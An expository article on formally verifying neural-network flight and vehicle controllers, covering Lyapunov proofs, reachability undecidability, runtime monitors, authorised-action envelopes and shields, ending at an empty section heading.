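# Verifying learned controllers whose outputs cannot be listed in advance

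## Learned controllers and why their outputs cannot be listed

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands, such as an airliner's autopilot or a thermostat. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule that leads from measurement to command, and another engineer can read and challenge it. A learned controller's rule comes from a training program instead. The program adjusts a large set of stored numbers until the controller's outputs match a set of examples well enough, or score well enough in simulation, and the rule is whatever those numbers compute.

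Anyone who wants to fly such a controller has to make claims about commands it has not yet issued, in situations that nobody has tried. There are too many of these to check individually. Engineers can still bound what the controller can do to the aircraft, and many of their methods check whether an output falls inside a set already proved safe, which doesn't require listing the outputs.

### The control loop

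Control engineers draw a control system as a loop of four parts: the plant, sensors, a controller and actuators. The plant is the physical system under control, here usually an aircraft or a spacecraft. Its state is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as position, speed and heading. Sensors measure the state, the controller computes a command from the measured state, and actuators, such as motors, valves and rudders, carry out the command. The plant moves, the sensors measure its new state, and the loop repeats.

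In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) write the state as x, the command as u and the plant as x⁺ = F(x, u), where x⁺ is the state one step later. The command must lie in a set U fixed in advance by the hardware's limits, such as how far a rudder can turn. Each command changes the state from which the controller computes the next one, so a small error can lead to a larger one, and a controller whose commands each look fine on their own may still steer the aircraft into danger.

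Training replaces the controller and leaves the rest of the loop unchanged. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a case that much of the later research builds on. The designers of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, had computed scores for five possible advisories (carry on, turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left or right) in millions of encounters between two aircraft. The table of scores took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was too much for certified flight computers, so Julian and his colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce it. Such a network is a chain of layers that each multiply their inputs by stored weights, add up the results and, in this design, set negative sums to zero.

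The network's weights start out random, so it performs badly at first. A formula called the loss function measures the gap between the network's scores and the table's. The training program uses the gradient of the loss to work out which way to adjust each weight to narrow the gap, and it repeats this many times. The finished network needed 2.4 megabytes, and in simulated encounters it beat the table on most of the team's measures.

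Nobody can read those weights the way one reads a written rule or looks up a table entry. Still, once training stops and the weights stay fixed, the same input run through the same arithmetic gives the same advisory every time. Camacho (2026), an employee of a software-testing vendor, is therefore wrong about the networks discussed here when he claims in *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems* that deep-learning models, unlike classical software, do not give the same output for the same input. But nobody knows the advisory for an input that nobody has tried, and a slightly different input may give a different advisory.

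### Three ways in which a list fails

The first obstacle is that a command can be continuous. If the controller can output any rudder angle between −20 and 20 degrees, there are infinitely many possible outputs, and no list can contain them all. A computer stores the angle with finitely many digits, so the list is technically finite, but a 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion bit patterns, and the engineer would have to examine them again for every state of the aircraft.

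Some controllers have only a handful of outputs, but the inputs that lead to each output cannot be listed. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that choose among nine advisories, from "clear of conflict" and "do not climb" up to an order to strengthen a climb to at least 2,500 feet per minute. The inputs are continuous: the other aircraft's relative altitude (up to 8,000 feet either way), the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time left before they come close horizontally. Katz and her colleagues plotted the advisories as a coloured map. They point out that a solid patch of "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" does not guarantee that the network gives that advisory throughout the region, because the plotting program evaluated only finitely many points.

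A small calculation shows how quickly a table of cases gets out of hand. Take five inputs and allow each of them 1,000 values. The table then has

1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ cases.

A grid with 1,000 values for each of five inputs has 10¹⁵ points. A computer that checks a million points a second needs 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, to check them all. Adding a sixth input raises that to 32,000 years, and halving the grid spacing in five dimensions multiplies the work by 32. Even a complete check covers only the grid points, and real sensor readings generally fall between them.

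Working tables are much coarser than this. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, give the dimensions of an ACAS Xu table as 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12, just under 90 million states, with one such table for each of the five previous advisories. A computer can go through a list of that size, and they did so for parts of it, comparing five of the published networks with the table. The networks agreed with the table on 92 to 99 per cent of the states where it gives "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 per cent of those that call for a turn. Since "clear of conflict" states fill most of the table, a sample drawn evenly from all of it would have made these networks look good.

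The cases can sometimes be listed. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding every measurement to a grid before it reaches the network, so that the network receives only grid points and a computer can run them all. The controller then no longer distinguishes between readings that round to the same point. Without rounding, running every grid point proves less, because the network can also receive inputs between the points. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) swept a complete grid for two simplified collision-avoidance systems. They note that their sweep certifies agreement with the table only at the grid points, while an earlier method that proves a statement about each box of the grid also covers the continuous regions. Rounding helps only when there are few inputs. A camera image of 100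 by 100 grey pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible values.

Lists also fail for sequences. The system that Katz et al. studied updates its advisory once a second, and an encounter may last 40 seconds. Nine choices made 40 times give 9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 × 10³⁸, sequences. The network would never produce most of them, but finding out which ones it would produce is the problem the list was supposed to solve. When the controller is a language model that writes out a plan, even a single output is a sequence. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁹⁴ messages of twenty fragments.

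### What engineers have to show

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish four similar terms used in checking systems. Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements. Validation assesses whether it meets the needs of the people who will use it. Certification determines whether it conforms to a set of criteria or standards for systems of its class. Assurance is justified confidence that the system works as intended, based on evidence gathered during development. A network that perfectly matches its collision-avoidance table would pass verification but could still fail validation if the designers computed the table for the wrong kind of air traffic. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof or a computation that covers every case.

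The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American civil aviation. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way for large aircraft to meet its rule on aircraft systems. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Any such condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that no one expects it to happen during the whole operating life of all airplanes of the type. Its average probability must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less.

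The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s the British regulator, preparing to certify Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that roughly a tenth of them came from aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so the regulator assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept this limit because aircraft designed under it have had an acceptable safety record.

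No test programme can demonstrate such a rate directly. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 114 years to accumulate a billion hours, and even with no failures, that would not be enough. If failures occur at a constant rate, it takes about three billion failure-free hours to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The number also may not suit a learned controller. The FAA confines it to "statistically controllable" hazards, a description that fits a worn bearing or a broken wire reasonably well. A trained network that gives the wrong advisory for one geometry gives it every time that geometry occurs, so its failure rate depends on how often traffic produces that geometry. Camacho uses the term "functional insufficiency" for cases like this, where every component works as designed but the outcome is still unsafe.

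The FAA handles mistakes in requirements and design separately from random failures. For simple systems, it accepts exhaustive tests and direct inspection. For complex ones, it says exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical and accepts development assurance instead, a planned and documented process for finding and correcting errors. That process developed around software whose requirements an engineer can trace to lines of code. Requirements cannot be traced to trained weights in this way.

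### Safety properties, model checking and runtime monitoring

To prove anything, an engineer first needs an exact statement of what must never happen. Hobbs and her co-authors give the example of two aircraft in formation at the same altitude, a leader at position (x_L, y_L) and a wingman at (x_W, y_W), which must never come closer than 30 metres. As an inequality the property reads

√((x_L − x_W)² + (y_L − y_W)²) − 30 ≥ 0.

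The states that satisfy it make up the constraint set. The set is infinite, but anyone with a calculator can check whether a given state is in it.

This inequality alone is too weak a test. A wingman 31 metres from the leader and closing fast satisfies it but will soon break it, because no turn or climb within the aircraft's limits can prevent that. Engineers therefore look for a smaller set, the safe set, which contains only states from which some permitted control can keep the aircraft inside the constraint set for ever.

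Model checking is used before flight to find out whether a system can violate a required property. A program explores every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach and reports any that violates the property. This works directly when the model has a finite number of states. For continuous motion, the engineer first groups the states into cells. Katz and her co-authors illustrate the procedure with a toy problem in which a neural network moves an agent across a slippery floor with a pit in the middle. The network picks one of four directions. The agent moves in that direction 70 per cent of the time and slips in each of the other three 10 per cent of the time.

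A verification tool first finds, for each cell of the floor, every direction that the network might choose anywhere inside it. A second program then computes the probability of ending in the pit from each cell, always assuming the worst of those directions and the worst cell in which the agent could land. This probability may be higher than the model's true probability, but never lower, and the method covers infinitely many starting points with a finite number of cells. The bound applies only to the model, so if the real floor is more slippery than 70 per cent, the real probability may exceed it.

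In runtime monitoring, a small program checks the system's actual state, or the command the controller proposes, against a stated condition while the system runs. The monitor checks only the current run, so it needs little computation, but a flight without alarms provides no assurance about later flights. Detection is also of little use unless there is still time to act and a trustworthy way to do so. In the formation flight, an alarm at 29 metres is useless, so the monitor has to test for departure from the safe set instead.

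### Testing membership in a permitted set

Suppose an engineer has proved that any turn rate between −3 and 3 degrees per second is safe in the present state. This set has infinitely many members, but checking whether a proposed turn rate belongs to it takes two comparisons. The work does not grow with the number of commands the controller might have issued or with the size of the network. Each output can therefore be checked without listing all the possible outputs in advance. The authorised-action envelope is the general form of such a set. For each state, it contains the commands proved to keep the plant in the safe set.

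An engineer can apply the membership test in flight, to each command as it comes. Hobbs and colleagues stress that this kind of safety mechanism does not depend on how the main controller works inside, so a team can retrain the controller without repeating the safety proof. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

The other option is to prove before flight that the network's output stays within the envelope for all states of interest. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, describes earlier work that did this for collision avoidance. Researchers used a theorem prover to prove an envelope safe, derived a specification for the network from that envelope, and showed that any network meeting the specification has the same safety guarantee, with no time limit.

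Either way, the hard part is showing that every command in the set leads to a state where a safe command is again available, and that requires equations of motion simple enough to analyse. Hobbs and her co-authors warn that guarantees derived from these equations are invalid where the real system departs significantly from them. Measurement errors can cause similar problems. If the position sensors can misjudge the separation by 5 metres, a measured 30 metres may be 25. Engineers can shrink the permitted set to allow for such errors, but the system will then reject some commands that would have done no harm.

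A proof about an envelope is evidence about equations, and it applies to the vehicle only as far as those equations describe it. Exhaustive computation on the trained network is evidence about the actual weights. Open-loop verification of this kind proves properties of the network's outputs without considering the plant. Closed-loop verification also covers how the controller and plant affect each other, though *Vancomycert* notes that approximation errors accumulate with each step and restrict the usual tools to a limited period. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scale as an unsolved problem for network verification, along with the narrow range of properties the tools can express.

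The difference between the two forms matters in practice. Researchers had proved a set of avoidance properties of early ACAS Xu networks in open loop, but *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) later reported that the compressed system was unsafe in closed loop.

Runtime enforcement, experiments, flight records and certification rules should each be judged by what they show about the vehicle that flies. Runtime enforcement acts on the vehicle itself, provided the sensors and the fallback work. Experiments in simulators and on test beds show what happened in the cases tried. Flight records come from real aircraft in real weather, but they cover a tiny fraction of a billion hours. Certification rules record what an authority will accept, which can be more or less than the engineering supports.

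## What makes a control law analysable

A conventional control law is a formula with a few constants in it, and standard mathematics can establish what it does to the aircraft. Having a formula isn't enough, though, because a neural network is a formula too. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two tiny networks of the same shape. Both use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, where ReLU(z) means max(0, z). The weights of one are all 0, 1 or −1, and a reader can confirm in a line or two what it computes:

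ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) = max(x₁, x₂).

The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It turns (3, 2) into 3.049 and (4, 93) into 92.79, so it may be a rough version of the same function, but Bollig remarks that what it computes is less clear. Trained controllers resemble this one, but with thousands of weights.

### Linearisation and margins

An aircraft's equations of motion are nonlinear, so engineers pick a flight condition, such as level flight at a given speed and altitude, and approximate the equations near it with linear ones, x′ = Ax + Bu, where x is the state, x′ is its rate of change, u is the control input, and A and B are matrices of constants. If the control law is also linear, u = −Kx, engineers can check stability by computing the eigenvalues of A − BK. If all of them have negative real parts, every small disturbance dies away.

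This holds only near the chosen condition, so engineers repeat the analysis at many conditions and vary the controller's constants with speed and altitude, a practice called gain scheduling. In *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) found that they needed gain scheduling even for a law that adapts itself in flight. In simulations of a Cessna Citation II, the law followed commands less accurately at 85 metres per second than at 105 until they scheduled one of its settings.

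Since the model is never exact, engineers also require margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the aircraft's response can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate. Before flight, engineers search for the worst combination of modelling errors. For the Citation, Konatala and colleagues let the centre of gravity shift by 5 centimetres either way and the pitch damping vary by 10 per cent, among other things, and used a genetic algorithm to search for bad combinations. Such a search can find a bad case but cannot prove that none exists. They relied on it because there is little theory for computing the margins of adaptive laws.

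### A Lyapunov function worked through

Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a spacecraft that moves along a line, with position x₁, velocity x₂ and an acceleration u between −1 and 1:

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = u, with the law u = −x₁ − x₂.

Position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1. The system is already linear, and its eigenvalues, −0.5 ± 0.87i, have negative real parts. Without the thrust limit, the loop would stay stable if the thruster's actual strength were any positive multiple of the modelled strength. The phase margin is about 52 degrees, which corresponds to a delay of about 0.7 seconds.

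These numbers show that the spacecraft settles, but not how far it strays first. For that, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and always falling. Hobbs and colleagues give

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

Its rate of change follows from the chain rule, with x₂ in place of x₁′ and −x₁ − x₂ in place of x₂′:

V′ = 2.4x₁x₂ + 0.2x₂² − 0.2x₁(x₁ + x₂) − 2.2x₂(x₁ + x₂)
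= −0.2x₁² − 2x₂².

The x₁x₂ terms cancel, since 2.4 − 0.2 − 2.2 = 0. V′ is therefore negative everywhere except at the target, so V keeps falling and the state settles at zero. The ellipse V ≤ 1 is also invariant, meaning that a state inside it never leaves. It extends to 0.92 in position and 0.96 in velocity, so it fits inside the permitted square. The ellipse covers 69 per cent of the square, and the proof does not show whether states that start in the other 31 per cent stay within the square.

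The thrust limit needs a separate check, because at some points in the ellipse the law asks for an acceleration of 1.27. Where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, the thruster delivers only u = −1, and the rate becomes

V′ = x₂(2.4x₁ + 0.2x₂ − 2.2) − 0.2x₁.

In that part of the ellipse, x₁ and x₂ are positive and the bracket is negative, so V still falls. By symmetry, V also falls where x₁ + x₂ is below −1.

### Model checking a conventional autopilot

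The calculation assumes exact sensors and a law that acts continuously. Real autopilots run several laws at different rates and have to cope with faulty sensors, and model checking helps to analyse these features. *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (Bozzano, Fall and colleagues, 2026) studies an open-source benchmark that represents a medium-range airliner cruising at 10,000 metres and 230 metres per second. Its altitude and vertical-speed laws run 50 times a second, and its airspeed law 100 times.

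The benchmark's four requirements are written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about behaviour over time. After a command to climb at 2.5 metres per second, the aircraft must settle to within 5 per cent of that speed in 10 seconds and stay there. It may overshoot by at most 10 per cent, must go from 10 to 90 per cent of the commanded change in speed within 6 seconds, and must keep its lasting error within 5 per cent.

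Symbolic analysis could not handle the plant's nonlinear equations, so Bozzano and colleagues linearised them. A model checker then used the linearised model to generate test scenarios guaranteed to cover the fault combinations they had specified. They simulated each scenario with the original nonlinear equations and used automatically generated monitors to check whether the recorded runs met the requirements.

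All four requirements held at the normal level of sensor noise, a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels. At 25 decibels the aircraft failed to settle, and at 15 it also overshot. The settling requirement also failed when the vertical-speed reading shrank by just 0.0025 metres per second every second. After 50 seconds the error is 0.125 metres per second, which is the whole 5 per cent tolerance. With three sensors for each quantity and a voter to compare them, one faulty sensor per group broke none of the requirements.

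These verdicts cover the simulated runs and are not a proof about all of the aircraft's behaviour. For the version without spare sensors, ordinary simulation with hand-built checks gave the same verdict in every case. The model checker added a guarantee that the tests included every specified combination of faults.

### Putting a network in place of the law

The spacecraft's law, with its thrust limit included, is already a small ReLU network:

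u = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Each unit is either off, with output zero, or on. For any fixed set of units that are on, the whole network is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. Two units allow four on-off patterns, but only three occur here, and the proof above treated them one by one. A network of N units can have up to 2ᴺ affine pieces, so 270 units allow up to about 10⁸¹.

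The true number of pieces may be far smaller. With two inputs and a single layer of 270 units, each unit switches along a straight line, and 270 lines cut the plane into at most 36,586 pieces. Extra inputs and layers raise this limit quickly. An engineer can in principle repeat the Lyapunov calculation on every piece, but has to find one function V that decreases along trajectories in all of them.

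Even for a single step, it is hard to determine whether any input in a given set produces a bad output, when the inputs and the bad outputs are both described by linear inequalities. Without ReLUs, the network is affine and the question is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. With ReLUs, the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but every known algorithm takes exponentially long on some networks. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) credits this result to Guy Katz and his colleagues, with later repairs to the proof by Sälzer and Lange.

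Flight controllers often have only a few inputs, but this does not guarantee that they are easy to verify. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) study the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network's output can ever be positive. They show that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no algorithm solves this problem in time polynomial in network size with an exponent that stays fixed as the number of inputs increases. They also prove that estimating a network's largest output is NP-hard, even to within a constant factor.

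All this assumes the weights are known exactly. When they are uncertain, verifying even a network without ReLUs is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026). This holds however tight the tolerances are. These are worst-case results, and verification tools do finish on particular networks.

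### Reachability over unlimited time

A program can always answer the one-step question eventually, by checking every piece if necessary, but this is not true of questions over unlimited time. Schilling and Zimmermann consider a network and a plant that interact forever, and ask whether any state in a starting set ever leads to a target set, such as the set of collisions. They prove that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every such system. Researchers already knew this for sufficiently complex plants, even without a controller. The 2024 proof shows that the problem remains undecidable even when the plant is trivial.

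In the proof, the network simulates a two-counter machine, a simple computer with a numbered program and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each line of the program adds one to a counter, subtracts one unless the counter is at zero, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. The last line stops the machine. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it ever stops.

Three numbers describe the machine at any moment: the current line p and the two counters, c and d. They are the network's three inputs, and its three outputs are the same numbers one step later. For each line ℓ, some of the units compute a switch a that equals 1 when p = ℓ and 0 otherwise. One way to build it is

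a = ReLU(1 − ReLU(p − ℓ) − ReLU(ℓ − p)).

If line ℓ adds one to c, then p + a and c + a are the new values, and they change nothing when the machine is on another line. For subtraction, ReLU(c − a) gives the new counter. If line ℓ jumps to line m when c is zero, the new line is

p + a + (m − ℓ − 1) · ReLU(a − c),

because ReLU(a − c) equals 1 only when line ℓ is current and c is zero. The network computes the blocks for all lines side by side, adds up their results and subtracts the surplus copies of the input.

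The plant returns the command as the next state. Starting from (0, 0, 0), the loop follows the machine's run step by step, and it reaches the last line if and only if the machine stops. A program that decided reachability would therefore decide whether the machine stops, which no program can do in general. Six hidden layers are enough, however long the machine's program is.

The construction needs counters that can grow without limit and stay exact. A flight computer has only finitely many states, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it, but it still has too many to search.

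Schilling and Zimmermann show that for some plants, including those with several modes that are each linear, a program can confirm that the system is unsafe. The program computes the reachable states step by step and stops if it finds one in the unsafe target set. If the system is safe, the program may run for ever.

### How an invariant reduces the question to one step

An engineer with a particular aircraft doesn't need a program that works for every system. It is enough to find a suitable set of states, called an inductive invariant. Tiwari, in *Formally Analyzing Adaptive Flight Control*, gives three conditions for it:

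- every starting state is in the set;
- from every state in the set, one step leads to a state in the set;
- every state in the set is safe.

The system then stays in the set at every later step. Only the middle condition involves the controller, and it concerns a single step. For a ReLU network with a linear plant and a set bounded by flat faces, checking it is a problem of the NP-complete kind, which is hard but can be solved by a program. In continuous time, the corresponding condition is that the state never crosses the set's boundary outwards, and the ellipse V ≤ 1 satisfies it.

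The undecidability theorem still holds because someone must first find the invariant set. If every safe system had an invariant that a program could recognise, one program could try candidate invariants while another searched for a reachable bad state, and one of the two would always finish. This would decide reachability for the networks in the proof, which is impossible. Some safe systems therefore have no such invariant, so failing to find one does not show that a system is unsafe.

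*Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses inductive invariants to prove that a system stays safe indefinitely. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) also proves indefinite safety, starting from an envelope of permitted commands already proved safe.

### Tiwari's analysis of an adaptive flight controller

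In *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Tiwari analysed a neural controller that keeps learning in flight, a design related to the one NASA flew on a modified F-15. His method fixes the form of a Lyapunov-like function in advance but leaves a few constants unspecified. A program then looks for values of those constants that satisfy the proof's conditions in every state. The search is bounded because it covers only functions of the chosen form.

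The controller compares the desired roll, pitch and yaw rates with the actual ones. A conventional law corrects the error e and its accumulated total z, with constants Kp and Ki. Damage adds an unknown term to the aircraft's motion, and the network tries to cancel it. Writing w for the mismatch between the network's correction and the damage term, each axis obeys

e′ = −Kp e − Ki z + w, z′ = e.

Tiwari first assumed that w² never exceeds 1. He proved that e² then always returns to 1 or less, whatever the damage, the network's weights or its basis functions (the fixed functions of the state and the command that the weights multiply). The error may exceed 1 in between. The bound is loose, since in his simulation of a damaged wing the roll rate stayed within about 0.2 even without the network. A further result, which assumes no bound on w, is that e² always comes back down to 0.05w² or less,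 at least in the limit.

The first proof is short enough to check by hand. With V = e² + bz²,

V′ = −2Kp e² + 2(b − Ki)ez + 2ew.

If b = Ki, the middle term vanishes, and V falls whenever |e| is greater than |w|/Kp. Tiwari reports b = 10, but his listed constants give Ki = 12.25, 6.25 and 4 on the three axes, so the middle term remains and V can rise when z is large. His figures would fit Kp = 5 and Ki = 10. Setting b = Ki on each axis repairs the first proof, but the factor 0.05 then holds only for roll, and becomes 0.08 for pitch and 0.125 for yaw.

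Neither result covers the learning itself, but a third analysis includes the rule that updates the weights. It proves the combined system stable, assuming that the damage and the basis functions' values stay constant. Tiwari considers constant damage reasonable but calls the other assumption strong, because these values normally change with the aircraft's motion. In his slides *Formally Analyzing Adaptive Flight Control*, he gives the warning "You verify what you model". He also derives bounds on the weights there, assuming that some ideal set of weights would cancel the damage exactly.

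### Leaving the learned law unanalysed

Tiwari's first proof treats the network as a disturbance of limited size and analyses the conventional law around it. Hobbs and colleagues go further and assume nothing about the learned controller in their safety argument. In the spacecraft example, the network may command any acceleration from −1 to 1. A monitor computes V every 0.1 seconds and switches to the fallback u = −x₁ − x₂ if V is at least 0.7. Inside the ellipse, no permitted command can raise V faster than about 2.81 per second, so if V is below 0.7 at one check, it cannot pass 1 before the next.

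The proof still depends on its model of the plant, and analysing the network would not have changed that. If damage halves the thrust, the fallback law still brings the spacecraft to rest eventually, but V rises whenever x₁ and x₂ are equal and nonzero. The state can then leave the ellipse, so the proof no longer guarantees that it stays within the permitted square. Hobbs and colleagues suggest modelling such deviations as uncertainty and looking for a set that is invariant under all of them.

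The argument also assumes accurate measurements of x₁ and x₂ and a monitor that runs on time. If the monitor checked only every 0.2 seconds, V could rise by up to 0.56 between checks, and a threshold of 0.7 would be too high. Even with checks every 0.1 seconds, the network keeps control only in the region where V is below 0.7, which covers 48 per cent of the permitted square.

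## Envelopes of authorised actions and how they are proved

The monitor in the spacecraft example tests only the state. When V reaches 0.7, the fallback takes over, even if the network was about to slow the spacecraft. An authorised-action envelope also tests the proposed command, so the learned controller keeps control as long as its commands are safe.

### Constraint set, safe set and envelope

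The constraint set C contains every state x that satisfies all the inequalities φᵢ(x) ≥ 0. A subset S of C is control invariant if, from each state in S, some permitted control keeps the plant in S. The safe set is the largest control invariant subset of C, which control theorists call the viability kernel. Hobbs and colleagues use "safe set" more loosely, for any subset of C that a control law keeps the plant inside. Engineers can rarely compute the largest set for a complicated plant, so they usually use a smaller one that they can prove is control invariant.

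Given such a set S, the envelope at a state x is

E(x) = {u in U : holding u for one control period keeps the plant in C and leaves it in S}.

The proof has to show that E(x) contains at least one command for every x in S. Every command in E(x) leads to another state in S, where the envelope again contains a command. By induction, the plant never leaves C, whichever authorised commands the controller outputs.

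### A braking example

Hobbs and colleagues reuse the spacecraft's equations, with the same limits on u, for a vehicle that moves towards an obstacle at x₁ = 0. Its position x₁ is negative until it gets there, and its speed is x₂. With distances in metres and times in seconds, the rule is

−x₁ ≥ 0.

At full braking the vehicle stops after x₂ seconds and x₂²/2 metres. It can avoid the obstacle only if this distance is no more than −x₁, so while the vehicle is approaching, the safe set is

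−2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0.

If the vehicle is at rest or moving away, every state with x₁ ≤ 0 is safe.

Suppose that x₁ = −8 and x₂ = 3, and that the controller issues a new command each second. Full braking would stop the vehicle in 4.5 metres, so the state is safe. A monitor that checked only the rule would permit any command here, because even at full acceleration the vehicle is still 4.5 metres short of the obstacle a second later. But by then its speed is 4 and it needs 8 metres to stop, so no later command can prevent the collision.

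The envelope excludes full acceleration. One second after a command u, the position is −5 + u/2 and the speed is 3 + u. The new state is in the safe set if

−2(−5 + u/2) − (3 + u)² ≥ 0,

which simplifies to

u² + 7u − 1 ≤ 0.

Within the vehicle's limits, the inequality holds for every u from −1 to about 0.14. Checking whether the envelope contains a proposed command takes one evaluation of the inequality.

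The envelope depends on the state and on how often the controller acts. At x₁ = −4.5 and the same speed, the inequality becomes u² + 7u + 6 ≤ 0, and the envelope contains only full braking. At x₁ = −8, if the controller issued a command every half second, the envelope would contain every u from −1 to 1, because a bad command would do less harm before the next one replaced it.

Testing only the state at the end of each second can miss a collision during that second. For example, a vehicle 0.05 metres from the obstacle, moving towards it at 0.25 metres per second with the command u = −0.5, needs 0.0625 metres to stop, so it overruns the obstacle by 0.0125 metres. It then reverses, and by the end of the second it is back 0.05 metres from the obstacle and moving away, which counts as a safe state. The definition of E(x) therefore covers the whole control period. At x₁ = −8 and x₂ = 3, a collision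 can't be missed this way, because no command brings the speed below 2 metres per second within the second.

### Proving an envelope with differential dynamic logic

The braking example is simple enough for algebra by hand. For larger systems, engineers can write the controller and the physics as one program and prove a theorem about all its runs. Differential dynamic logic (dL), developed by the computer scientist André Platzer, is a logic for such programs, which combine ordinary instructions with differential equations. The programs can also be nondeterministic, meaning that at some points they leave open which of several things happens next. A proof must cover every possibility.

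Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate the method with a train that must stop before a point e. The train has position x and speed v, and its controller acts at least every T seconds. It may always brake, with acceleration −B. It may accelerate at rate A only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e.

The left-hand side is the point where the train would come to rest if it accelerated for T seconds and then braked. The program doesn't specify which of the permitted options the controller takes, so it stands for every controller that respects the condition, including a trained network. The theorem has the form

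Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)∗] Safe.

In words, if the train starts in a state that satisfies Init, then Safe (x ≤ e) holds after any number of rounds in which the controller chooses an action and the train moves.

The proof needs an inductive invariant, which Feng and colleagues call a loop invariant. For the train it is x + v²/2B ≤ e, which means that the train can still stop in time. This implies x ≤ e, since v²/2B is never negative. While the train brakes, x + v²/2B changes at the rate v − v = 0, so the invariant continues to hold. While the train accelerates, the sum grows at the rate v(1 + A/B) and is largest after T seconds, when it equals the left-hand side of the condition on acceleration, which the controller has already checked is at most e. The controller always has an option, because braking is allowed unconditionally.

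An engineer carries out such a proof in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for dL, by supplying the invariant and guiding the difficult steps. The program checks every step. ModelPlex, a related tool, then derives a monitor from the proved controller. The monitor takes the current state and the proposed command, evaluates a formula in ordinary arithmetic and returns true or false. For the train, this formula is the condition on acceleration. The engineer also specifies a fallback for rejected commands, which for the train is full braking. This adds little work because the proof already has to show that a permitted command exists in every state.

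Machine checking matters because formulas like these are easy to get slightly wrong. Feng and colleagues also give a version in which the controller may choose any acceleration from −B to A. When the train's behaviour is known exactly, the condition in this version reduces to the inequality of the braking example, and it also misses some overruns between checks. With A = B = T = 1 and e = 0, it permits the command −0.5 at x = −0.05 and v = 0.25, and the train stops beyond its limit. The formula needs an extra condition for commands that stop the train within the control period. Feng and colleagues use this version only as an illustration, and the trains in their experiments choose only between braking and accelerating.

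### Computing an envelope by solving a game

A program can also compute an envelope without a human-made proof if the engineer first reduces the plant to a finite number of states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats the reduced system as a game between the controller and its environment. In each round, the environment chooses what happens next from what the model allows, and the controller chooses an action. The controller wins if the game never reaches a forbidden state.

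To solve the game, a program starts with all the states that are not forbidden. It removes any state from which the environment can force the play out of the remaining set, whatever the controller does. Removing one state may mean that others must be removed too, so the program repeats this step until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region, the finite counterpart of the safe set. The envelope at each state consists of the actions certain to keep the play in the winning region. Alshiekh and colleagues call the resulting program a shield.

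One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and when the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Combining these rules with the model of the tank gives a game with 602 states.

The computed shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, which would take the level past 99, the highest reading that the model treats as safe. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres. Once the valve closes, 3 litres could drain before it may open again, leaving the minimum of 1. The limits of 93 and 4 follow from the flow rates and the three-second rule, and were not written into the specification.

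Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, given the information in the model, the shield never blocks an action unnecessarily. For every blocked action, they construct an environment that fits both the model and all observations so far, and in which the action would carry some probability of a violation whatever the learner did afterwards. The real environment may be much less dangerous than the constructed one, but the model does not contain enough information to tell them apart.

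### The proved envelope for ACAS X

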